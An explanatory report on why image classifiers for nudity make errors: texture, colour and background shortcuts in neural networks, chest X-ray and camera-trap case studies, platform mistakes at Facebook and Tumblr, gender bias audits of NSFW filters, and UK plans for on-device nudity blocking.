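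Yahoo released its network, Open NSFW, on 30 September 2016. Two of its engineers, quoted in The Register (2016), knew of no other open-source model for the task. People chose the five numbers in the Kovač rule, whereas a training program set the 5,944,514 in Open NSFW, according to Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*. In Yahoo's account in its notes to *open nsfw*, the network first learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, most of which have nothing to do with nudity. Yahoo then trained it further on its own pictures.

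A network with that training can use shapes, textures and surroundings as well as colour. It can learn to recognise a body in a black-and-white photograph, where any colour rule fails, and to give a dune a low score if the training pictures include enough dunes labelled "safe". Developers don't have to write a special rule for each mistake, like the one Platzer and colleagues added to reject sunsets.

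However, nothing in the training forces the network to ignore skin-like colour, and relying on colour prevents many errors. Jones and Rehg detected 85.8% of pornographic pictures using little else. Suppose a training set has 100,000 harmless pictures, 20 of them of deserts. A network that misclassified only the deserts would still be right on 99.98% of the harmless pictures, so training would do little to correct it. Colour would then be a shortcut, like those Wilde blames for the flagged flowers. Yahoo did not release its training pictures, so outsiders cannot check how many show deserts.

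A small experiment hints that Open NSFW has a problem with deserts. In October 2016 Gabriel Goh, a PhD researcher according to *NSFW "dreams"*, used another network to generate pictures of various places and scored them with Open NSFW. According to Yahoo's notes, a picture scoring below 0.2 is probably safe and one scoring above 0.8 is very probably unsuitable. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, the five "safe" desert pictures score 0.06, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, while the safe beaches all score 0.04 or less and the safe canyons 0.02 or less.

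Goh also found that the network calculates separate totals for "safe" and "unsafe". It subtracts the safe total from the unsafe total to get z, then converts z to a score with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Green hills and streams raised the safe total, probably because the harmless training pictures contained a lot of scenery. With an unsafe total of 1 and a safe total of 4, the score is about 0.05. If the safe total drops to 1, the score rises to 0.5, although nothing in the picture looks more like a body. A desert might therefore score high partly because it has no streams or green hills.

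This is weak evidence about real photographs, because the pictures were artificial and Goh chose which ones to show. It also doesn't isolate the effect of colour. Canyons are often as orange as deserts, yet the canyon pictures scored close to zero. Measuring that effect would require changing only the colour, for example by turning the sand blue and scoring the same picture again, which Goh did not do.

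## Experiments on texture, shape and background in neural networks

The Kovač rule consists of a few inequalities, so anyone can work out why it accepts sand as skin. Nobody can read the millions of weights in Open NSFW that way, so researchers alter pictures in controlled ways and check how a network's output changes. Most have studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the classic design whose first layer examines small patches of a picture. These networks were trained on ImageNet, the collection with which Yahoo began training Open NSFW. The experiments described here did not include nudity or weapon classifiers, so they show only what networks of this general kind tend to rely on.

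### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and fur appear together, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. A program then redrew the objects with the textures of other things, producing 1,280 pictures, including a cat with elephant skin.

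Ten people and four networks sorted these pictures into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on an icon. The researchers counted how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture, and ignored answers that matched neither:

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape} + \text{answers matching the texture}}$$

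The shape share was 95.9% for people. For the networks it was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). When the researchers told another group of people to ignore shape and name the texture, many answers still followed the shape.

A further test showed why a network could do well on ImageNet without using outlines. The researchers limited a version of ResNet-50 to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a cat. Its five best guesses still included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

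They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On these pictures, the network restricted to small patches scored only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0%, and its shape share on the elephant-skinned cats and similar pictures rose from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training pictures.

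The retrained network's first guess was right for 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, down from 76.1%. Training on both sets of pictures, followed by more training on the ordinary ones, gave 76.7%.

The textures without objects are the closest match to the desert photographs. ResNet-50 gave a picture filled with elephant skin a score of 81.4% for "Indian elephant", although the picture contained no trunk, ears or outline. This shows that a surface alone can produce a high score. The answer is understandable, since people also named nearly all the textures correctly and the network had to choose among ImageNet's categories, whereas a nudity classifier can answer "safe".

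Colour mattered much less, as the networks recognised the ordinary objects about as well in black and white. A nudity classifier that relies on skin colour has probably learned to do so from its own training pictures.

### Where the texture bias comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shapes. They trained networks to name either the shape or the texture in pictures where the two conflicted. One set of pictures showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

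The researchers traced much of the bias to a routine step in training. To add variety, programmers show the network a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A part that small may show a dog's fur but none of its outline. Using the centre of each picture instead raised ResNet-50's shape share from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Distorting colours and adding blur and noise also raised the shape share. Together with larger crops and longer training, these changes brought it to 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Developers who choose the version with the highest ImageNet accuracy would therefore reject this one.

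Hermann and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the values that AlexNet calculates in its middle layers. It identified the shape in 77.9% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 65.6%, even though AlexNet's own answers mostly followed the texture. The network had calculated the shape but gave it little weight in the final answer. A nudity classifier could likewise contain a good detector of body outlines and still give a high score to a picture without a body.

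### The challenge to the texture result

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflicting pictures favoured texture over shape. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so texture filled far more of the picture than the cat's outline did. The added textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The human participants clicked on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

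*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) independently supports the objection about the background. It reports a version of the test with the texture removed from the background, which raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by as much as training on restyled pictures did in the original test. Part of the original result therefore depended on how much of each picture the texture covered.

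Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs, instead of setting features against each other, and measured how much accuracy neural networks and 20 people retained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A grid of 9 pieces breaks up the overall outline, while a grid of 36 also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to black and white.

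The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a newer kind of network that learns by matching pictures to their captions.

| | Shuffled, 9 pieces | Shuffled, 36 pieces | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
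| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and nearly three quarters when the parts of objects were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

That conclusion is less secure than the table suggests, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 pieces left less than 18% of the shape, so smoothing would be expected to do less damage. The researchers acknowledge that no filter removes one feature completely without affecting the others, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces. They also took most of the photographs from those that a ResNet-50 had recognised with the greatest confidence, so the test provides little evidence about difficult pictures.

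### How the two tests can disagree about the same network

Even with perfect pictures, the two tests could give opposite answers. For example, a very simple network might give a category 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, then choose the category with the most points.

| Picture | Points for cat | Points for elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | cat |
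| Cat with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | elephant |
| Cat with its texture removed | 2 | 0 | cat |
| Elephant skin alone | 0 | 3 | elephant |

When shape and texture conflict, this network always classifies the image by texture, so its shape share is 0%. When the texture is removed, it still recognises every cat, so it keeps 100% of its accuracy. The conflict test shows which feature the network uses when the two disagree, but the removal test is needed to show whether it can recognise the image without that feature.

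The conflict test is more informative about false positives, because a harmless picture that the software flags usually has some feature of the category without the rest, like the elephant skin in the last row. The removal test is more useful for understanding misses, such as when the software fails to flag an indecent photograph in black and white.

The size of the texture bias is still disputed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the original conflicting pictures were hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could answer with any of their usual labels, they named the shape in 4% of these pictures on average and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

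A shape share also does not show how well a network recognises either feature. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape share as one that gets them right in 80% and 20%.

Kim and colleagues built a new test with 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Some pictures show only a shape, such as an hourglass, and others only a texture, such as the surface of a strawberry. A network gets 1 point if the right label is its first choice, 1/2 if it is the second and 1/100 if it is the hundredth. The test averages the points for shapes and textures separately. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures.

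However, shape and texture never conflict in the new pictures. The 0.49 means that ResNet-50 can use either feature about equally well when the picture shows it clearly, but it doesn't measure which one the network relies on when the two conflict. The claim that CNNs recognise only textures is wrong, but there is still good evidence that texture can override shape in many older networks.

What a network relies on also depends on its task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite photographs, it relied heavily on texture and noticeably on colour. On most of the medical collections, it relied strongly on colour. These results make it risky to assume that a nudity classifier uses colour as little as a network trained to recognise cats and trucks.

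### Animals in unfamiliar places

The background can also affect how a network labels an object. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with labels from a commercial recognition service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow".

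Three photographs prove little, so the researchers turned to camera traps, which take pictures automatically when an animal passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures have nearly the same background. The collection contained 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a network on pictures from 10 of the places, then tested it on other pictures from those places and on pictures from 9 new ones.

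| | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The species were mostly the same, in similar proportions, but the error rate more than doubled at the new places. Cropping the pictures removed most of the background and roughly halved the errors. It also made the animals larger in the images given to the network, so the improvement may not all be due to the missing background.

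Even with cropped pictures, the error rate more than doubled from familiar to new places, which suggests that background was not the whole problem. Lighting, the type of camera, and the animals' distance and angle also varied from place to place, and a cropped picture still contains some of the ground around the animal. The study is strong evidence that networks do worse in new surroundings, but weaker evidence that they were recognising the background instead of the animal.

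Adding more training pictures from the same places barely improved the network's accuracy at new places. It correctly classified 80.6% of the cropped animals there when trained on a quarter of the pictures, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that matching the error rate at familiar places would take about 20 times as many training examples.

Programs that only had to find an animal, not name its species, worked better in new places. Beery, Morris and Yang therefore proposed, in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019), using a general animal detector first, then a classifier trained with a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. The original pictures are still used as a test. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the African savanna to study how recognition carries over from one region to another.

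### Shortcuts

Texture and background can both serve as shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as everyday use.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape. Either rule worked for the training pictures, and nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended one.

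Developers usually set aside some of their pictures and test the finished network on those. Such a test cannot detect this kind of error, because the pictures set aside contain the same shortcut as the rest. A larger collection doesn't necessarily help, since even in a million pictures of cows, nearly all the cows may be on grass.

A shortcut can make a network miss an object, as with the cows by the sea, or cause a false positive. According to the same article, a network may label a green hillside with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". Sheep and grass appear together so often in photographs that grass alone can raise the score for sheep. Wilde gave the same kind of explanation for the flowers that police classifiers flagged.

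### A detailed case: chest X-rays

Medical researchers have traced shortcuts in more detail. In 2020 several groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington Allen School, 2021).

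The weakness was that the earlier groups had taken their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one set of sources and those of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement, using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, would therefore predict the label almost perfectly.

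The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The researchers then mapped which pixels most influenced the scores. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the picture or the small markers that show the body's left or right side.

Such maps can be misleading, so the researchers also altered the X-rays directly. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the change in score with the effect of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the negative X-ray's z, the total that is converted to a score, by 13.85, enough to turn a score of 0.001 into 0.999. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, their usual position in positive ones, raised z by 6.57. Both changes were much larger than those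 random patches usually produced.

These experiments show that the markers and shoulders affected the score, not just that they differed between the groups. The size of the effect in a typical X-ray is less certain, because the published figures come from individual examples. The networks had probably also learned something about the disease. When the researchers trained another program to make negative X-rays look positive, it altered the lungs in ways a radiologist would recognise.

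Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. The networks could use the patient's position in both sets of X-rays, and similar networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could improve its results by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

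Better image collections can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to check whether sharpness or contrast alone can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones. These features could separate them in a widely used collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The networks checked only those two features, so they could not rule out other shortcuts, such as markers or shoulders.

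The same problem could arise with police software. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on abuse images from seized phones and harmless pictures from a public collection of professional photographs. Poor lighting, low resolution and untidy bedrooms would predict the "abuse" label, and an ordinary family snapshot might get a high score because it looks like an amateur photograph. The remedy is to include harmless pictures taken with similar phones in similar rooms. For the police classifiers discussed earlier, too little is public about the harmless training pictures to tell whether the developers did this.

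### How far newer models have closed the gap

Networks that learn from pictures and text together do better on shape and texture. In the removal test, CLIP kept 75.8% of its accuracy when the researchers shuffled 36 pieces, almost the same as people. In Kim and colleagues' test, three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, all favoured shape. Only one of the three had shown a clear preference on the original conflict pictures.

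Learning from text may be part of the reason. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks with standard training still relied mostly on texture when it conflicted with shape, and adding guidance from language shifted them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) instead changes the order in which a network sees things, modelling training on the way human sight develops. Both papers measured the change with pictures whose texture and shape conflict, so the doubts about such tests apply to them as well.

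However, MobileNetV3, a newer but small network designed for phones, did worse than any other network Burgert and colleagues tested. It kept only 21.7% of its accuracy after the 36-piece shuffle, 76.1% without fine texture and 85.9% without colour. Cameras and phones that check pictures on their own processors may use networks of this size, so they don't necessarily benefit from progress in the largest models.

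There is less evidence of progress on background. Vision-language models take a picture and a question about it and answer in words, and many use a network like CLIP to process the picture. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that these models may still rely on the background when the object is absent or unclear. When the object is absent, this can cause a false positive. For example, a model might report a keyboard on a desk without one because most desks in its training pictures had one.

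Several research groups now test for this. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) edits pictures to separate objects that usually appear together, then checks whether a model still reports the missing one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects cases in which a model may rely too much on a common but unreliable pattern, and tests whether training on some of them helps with others.

A model can misidentify an object against an unusual background without being misled by the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 versions of CLIP and found that most failures were confusions between similar things. A model that calls a wolf on a beach a husky, for example, may simply have confused two similar animals. A fall in accuracy on new backgrounds can therefore exaggerate how much a model relies on the background.

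Some newer models rely on shape almost as much as people do to recognize everyday objects, at least when the pictures are clear. The background studies use different pictures and measures, and give no comparable figure for how much of the gap between models and people remains. The shape and texture tests covered networks like CLIP, not the large question-answering models that companies released in 2026.

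### From the laboratory to one flagged picture

Experiments show that a neural network can classify a picture of elephant skin as an elephant, which makes it more plausible that one could classify a picture of sand as a nude. But the experiments cannot show whether the Met's software was a neural network or used a skin-colour rule, because both could produce the same flag.

To find out what caused a particular flag, an investigator would need the original picture, the same version of the software and the threshold then in use. They could then change one feature at a time. If turning the sand blue lowered the score, colour would be the obvious explanation, but the score might also have fallen because blue sand is so unusual. Turning the sand green or grey, or changing the colour of the sky by the same amount, would help to distinguish between these explanations, as the random patches did for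 the X-rays.

Even a careful test may not find a single cause. Suppose a desert photograph has a total z of 2, which gives a score of 0.88, and the threshold is 0.8. Skin-like colour and the smooth surface each contribute 1 to the total. Removing either lowers the score to 0.73, and the software no longer flags the picture. It would then be equally true to say that the software flagged the photograph because of its colour or because of its smooth surface.

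Explaining why the software flagged one photograph doesn't show how common the error is. To measure that, someone would have to run the same software on several hundred ordinary desert photographs and count how many it flagged.

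## Nudity filters on platforms and phones

Researchers have made similar counts for pictures of people by running openly available nudity filters on thousands of harmless photographs. These filters matter most on social media, where a flag can hide a post or stop an advertisement before anyone looks at it.

### Onions, floppy disks and ballet dancers

In 2020 a garden shop in St John's, Newfoundland, tried to advertise Walla Walla onion seeds on Facebook with a photograph of onions in a wicker basket. Facebook rejected the advertisement as "overtly sexual". According to the BBC's *Why some onions were too sexy for Facebook*, the manager, Jackson McLean, guessed that the onions' round shapes could suggest breasts or buttocks. McLean appealed, and The Canadian Press (2020) reported on 7 October that Facebook had approved the advertisement.

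Meg Sinclair, Facebook Canada's head of communications, told the BBC that the company used automated technology to keep nudity off its apps, "but sometimes it doesn't know a Walla Walla onion from a, well, you know". Her statement confirms that software made the mistake, which companies seldom acknowledge, but not McLean's guess about the shapes. Because of the joke, the shop sold more of the seeds in three days than in the previous five years.

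Tumblr, a blogging platform, made a series of such errors in December 2018. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store the month before, after child abuse imagery was found on the site. Tumblr then announced a ban on adult content from 17 December. It had billions of posts to check in two weeks, so it turned to AI tools, as the Irish Times' *Tumblr adult content ban* explains. The Verge published *Tumblr is already flagging innocent posts as porn* (2018) on the day of the announcement.

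The actor Wil Wheaton posted the results of an image search for "beautiful men kissing", and Tumblr flagged the post within 30 seconds, almost certainly too fast for a human moderator to have reviewed it. Techdirt's *Tumblr's New 'No Sex' Rules Show The Problems Of FOSTA* reproduces examples from Sarah Burstein, who had posts about design patents flagged, including one on heart-shaped necklaces. PiunikaWeb's examples of flagged content include floppy disks, ballet dancers and a drawing of Wonder Woman carrying another superhero. According to the Independent's *Tumblr ban on pornography ban flags vast number of posts across site*, users said Tumblr's own posts were flagged too.

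People shared these examples because they were absurd, so they can't be used to estimate the false positive rate. But Tumblr's written rules don't explain the flags. PhoneArena's *Tumblr announces "adult content" ban that starts in two weeks* quotes exceptions for breastfeeding, health, and nudity in art "such as sculptures and illustrations", so flagging a drawing of a superhero was the filter's error. Other cases are harder to judge because Tumblr never clearly defined "adult content", as the digital rights group EFF complains in *What Tumblr’s Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*.

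### Nudes in art

When a platform removes an artwork, the artist often can't find out whether a filter or a moderator made the decision. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three openly available filters on 143 contemporary works that platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. They also tested the filters on older and newer nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and on pornography from Reddit. The table gives the share of each group that the filters flagged.

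| Filter | 143 removed works | 3,173 WikiArt nudes | 3,043 pornographic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo's network) | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble) | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it flagged less nudity in general and was no better at recognising art. Only 5 of the removed works were flagged by all three filters, and 55 were flagged by none. The flagged works tended to show a body near the centre with little around it.

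These results show that filters mistake art for pornography, but not that a filter removed any particular work, because the platforms keep their own software secret and also employ moderators. The percentages also depend on Riccio and colleagues' decision to count every artistic nude as safe. A platform that bans all nudity would count the same flags as correct.

### Higher scores for women

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell services that score pictures for nudity, and some also score "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is. Two journalists tested this kind of software on hundreds of photographs for the Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). In one comparison, Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and a picture of two men in underwear 14%.

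One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested the effect of a bra using photographs of himself. A photograph of him in long trousers with a bare chest scored below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and to 99% when the bra was beside him. The man was the same each time, so the bra must have raised the score, much as swapping the side markers did for the X-rays. The test involved only one person and one classifier, but a program that treats a bra as suggestive will tend to give women higher scores.

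The journalists suspected that such scores also limit how many people see a post. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the picture of the women got 8 views in an hour and the picture of the men got 655. The gap is suspicious, but LinkedIn did not confirm the cause, and one pair of posts is not enough to rule out other causes.

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women. The Guardian published examples but no overall error rates, so its article can't settle the disagreement.

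*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reports false-positive rates for other NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers. The researchers used two collections of pictures in which people had already labelled the apparent sex and skin tone of those shown. GCC has 11,106 pictures gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO has 11,628 pictures with labelled everyday objects. The researchers treated all of these pictures as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive.

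Of the three classifiers, NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network. CLIP-classifier feeds the output of CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, into a small network trained to recognise sexual content. CLIP-distance measures how closely a picture resembles 17 undisclosed concepts expressed in words, and flags the picture if any resemblance exceeds a threshold. It has no training of its own. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP-distance to black out unsuitable results.

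| False positive rate | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, GCC | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIP-classifier, GCC | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| CLIP-distance, GCC | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-CNN, MSCOCO | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier, MSCOCO | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| CLIP-distance, MSCOCO | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

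Most of these filters flag women more often than men, but the size of the gap varies with the filter and the pictures tested. CLIP-classifier flagged women about 28 times as often as men on the web pictures and about six times as often on MSCOCO, where CLIP-distance flagged both sexes at nearly the same rate. In the art tests, NudeNet and Private Detector flagged more female than male nudes, while OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of each.

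Part of the gap on GCC could come from differences in clothing. If the women in the pictures wear swimwear more often than the men, a filter that reacts to bare skin would flag them more often. The audit did not match the pictures by clothing. However, Leu and colleagues looked through the flagged photographs of women and found that most showed ordinary activities, including sports, eating and posing for a camera.

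The researchers also covered random parts of pictures and recorded how the score changed. The face usually had the most effect on CLIP-classifier's score. In one picture, a woman's face mattered most although a man with far more bare skin stood beside her. Women's faces are probably more common in the pornographic training pictures than in the harmless ones, so the classifier could use them as a shortcut for detecting pornography. It flagged only 1 of 11,685 photographs without people.

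The skin-tone result is less certain. All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often, but GCC had only 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people, and the 0.1% for NSFW-CNN represents a single photograph. The researchers also reported sex and skin tone separately, so some of the difference could be due to a different proportion of women in the two groups. A low false positive rate also does not mean that a filter works better for darker-skinned people. The old skin-colour rules often failed to recognise dark skin, and these classifiers might likewise miss explicit pictures of darker-skinned people more often. The researchers did not measure how many explicit pictures the classifiers missed, partly because downloading and keeping such pictures raises ethical problems.

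Flagging rates also varied with age. CLIP-distance flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children under 15. For all three classifiers, many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies undressed or in nappies.

### Mistaken objects and disputed definitions

CLIP-distance also misread sausages, bananas and doughnuts as indecent, and the doughnut's hole contributed most to its score. The other two classifiers passed the pictures that showed only food. These food results are the closest experimental match to the onion advertisement, and they make McLean's guess about round shapes more plausible.

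The bra is different because Microsoft's tool may have recognised it correctly. The disagreement is about whether a bra makes a picture sexual. Abeba Birhane, an expert on image collections, told the Guardian, "You cannot have one single uncontested definition of raciness." More training pictures wouldn't settle the disagreement, because somebody has to label them first.

Amazon's software labelled a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a breast examination "explicit nudity", which is defensible for a medical picture with partial nudity. Microsoft's rated it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, which is wrong. Amazon said that its service only returns labels and leaves human moderators to judge whether a picture is appropriate. But a customer that blocks every picture labelled "explicit nudity" will still block this one.

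Written rules can have the same effect as a biased filter. Instagram allowed men's nipples but required women to cover theirs, so a flag on a picture of a topless woman could be correct under an unequal rule. This makes it hard to explain why Instagram removed some pictures by Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, and kept others out of its Explore page. Wood, who relies on Instagram for all her business, called 2022 her worst year. The three companies' tools rated some of the pictures as racy or explicit, but Instagram has not said what role software played.

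### Whether newer models do better

Riccio and colleagues found that a method based on CLIP distinguished artistic nudes from pornography much better than the three filters did. The method used text as well as the picture, and text can supply some of the context that the pixels lack.

Large general-purpose models still fail to flag some nude and sexual pictures. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* tested classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini on 36,000 generated pictures, and reports that they missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. One difficult case is a picture of a single naked person in a crowd of dressed people. These miss rates don't show whether newer models flag fewer harmless pictures or treat men and women more equally.

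The British company SafeToNet makes HarmBlock, a filter that blocks nudity on children's phones. *How HarmBlock Works*, published in July 2026, describes early tests in which the filter wrongly flagged pigs, hairless animals and "skin-like textures". The developers corrected such errors with relabelled pictures and more training. They also checked error rates by age, gender and skin tone, but the document doesn't include the results.

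### Blocking nudity on the phone itself

HarmBlock works on the phone, without sending pictures to a company's computers. Muir explains in *The evangelicals who want to control kids’ mobile phones* that it takes regular low-resolution screenshots, analyses them and blocks anything that looks like nudity. It covers the camera, stored pictures, the browser and all apps.

Apple and Google offer milder filters. Apple's Communication Safety, introduced in 2021, detects nude pictures in Apple's messaging and video-call apps and warns the user. According to MacRumors' *UK Wants All iPhones to Block Explicit Images Unless You Prove Age* (2025), teenagers could dismiss the warning and view the picture, while children under 13 had to enter a passcode. Google had similar warnings in Google Messages. Neither company blocked nudity across the whole phone.

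In April 2026 Matt Jukes, the Metropolitan Police's deputy commissioner, called for phones that prevent children from taking nude photographs of themselves. The Independent's *Phone firms should use technology to stop children taking nudes* (2026) reports that Jukes wanted the protection built into the device so that it would not depend on each platform. On 8 June the UK government announced in *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* that Apple and Google had three months to block nudity on children's devices or face legislation.

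By then Apple had switched on its safety features by default for users who had not proved they were over 18, but these still didn't cover the camera or most other apps. When the deadline passed, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the companies had made progress, including on blocking pictures instead of blurring them, but not enough. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* describes a law under which filters would be on by default and cover the camera and every app, and only adults who had verified their age could take, view or send nude images. The government was still preparing the legislation in November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026).

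The case for filtering at the camera is strong because hash matching and platform filters can act only after someone has made a picture, whereas a phone could stop it from being taken. Abusers often persuade or blackmail children into photographing themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026) reports that 85% of the abuse reports it acted on in 2025 included at least one picture or video of this kind.

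Politicians have sometimes overstated how much of this material is self-generated. Nandy told Parliament that 91% of "these images" were (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). In the government's June announcement, 91% was the share of reports in 2024 that contained any self-generated material. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 25% of individual images and 45% of videos as self-generated in 2025. A working filter might still prevent a great deal of abuse.

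### What the accuracy figures mean for a child's phone

On its own test pictures, HarmBlock found 92.78% of the explicit ones and wrongly flagged 0.54% of the others, with an overall accuracy of 97.78%. These figures also reveal how many of the test pictures were explicit. If that share is b, then

$$0.9778 = 0.9278\,b + 0.9946\,(1 - b)$$

which gives b ≈ 0.25. With a quarter of the pictures explicit, about 98% of the flags were right.

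A child's phone normally shows far less nudity. Suppose a child sees 2,000 pictures in a day, 2 of them explicit. At the same rates, HarmBlock would usually catch both and also block about 11 harmless pictures, so only about 15% of its blocks would be right. The real figure could be higher, because the software acts only after several screenshots give the same result. It could be lower for a child who follows swimming or gymnastics. In *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?*, the phone maker HMD gives an accuracy of "up to 95%" from SafeToNet's user testing. That is lower than the test-set figure and doesn't separate wrong blocks from misses.

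SafeToNet has chosen to accept some wrong blocks. It warns on its help page, *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content*, that HarmBlock may block people in underwear or swimwear. British law could lead other companies to do the same. The government wants it to be "impossible" for a child to take or see a nude image, but a filter that finds 92.78% of explicit pictures misses about 7 in every 100. If companies face penalties for misses but not for wrong blocks, they have a strong incentive to lower the threshold for blocking an image.

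### What a wrong block costs

A teenager may be able to reveal a wrongly blurred picture with one tap, but can't take a photograph at all if the software wrongly blocks the camera. TechRadar's *A spy in your pocket?* argues that blocking therefore demands much higher precision than blurring.

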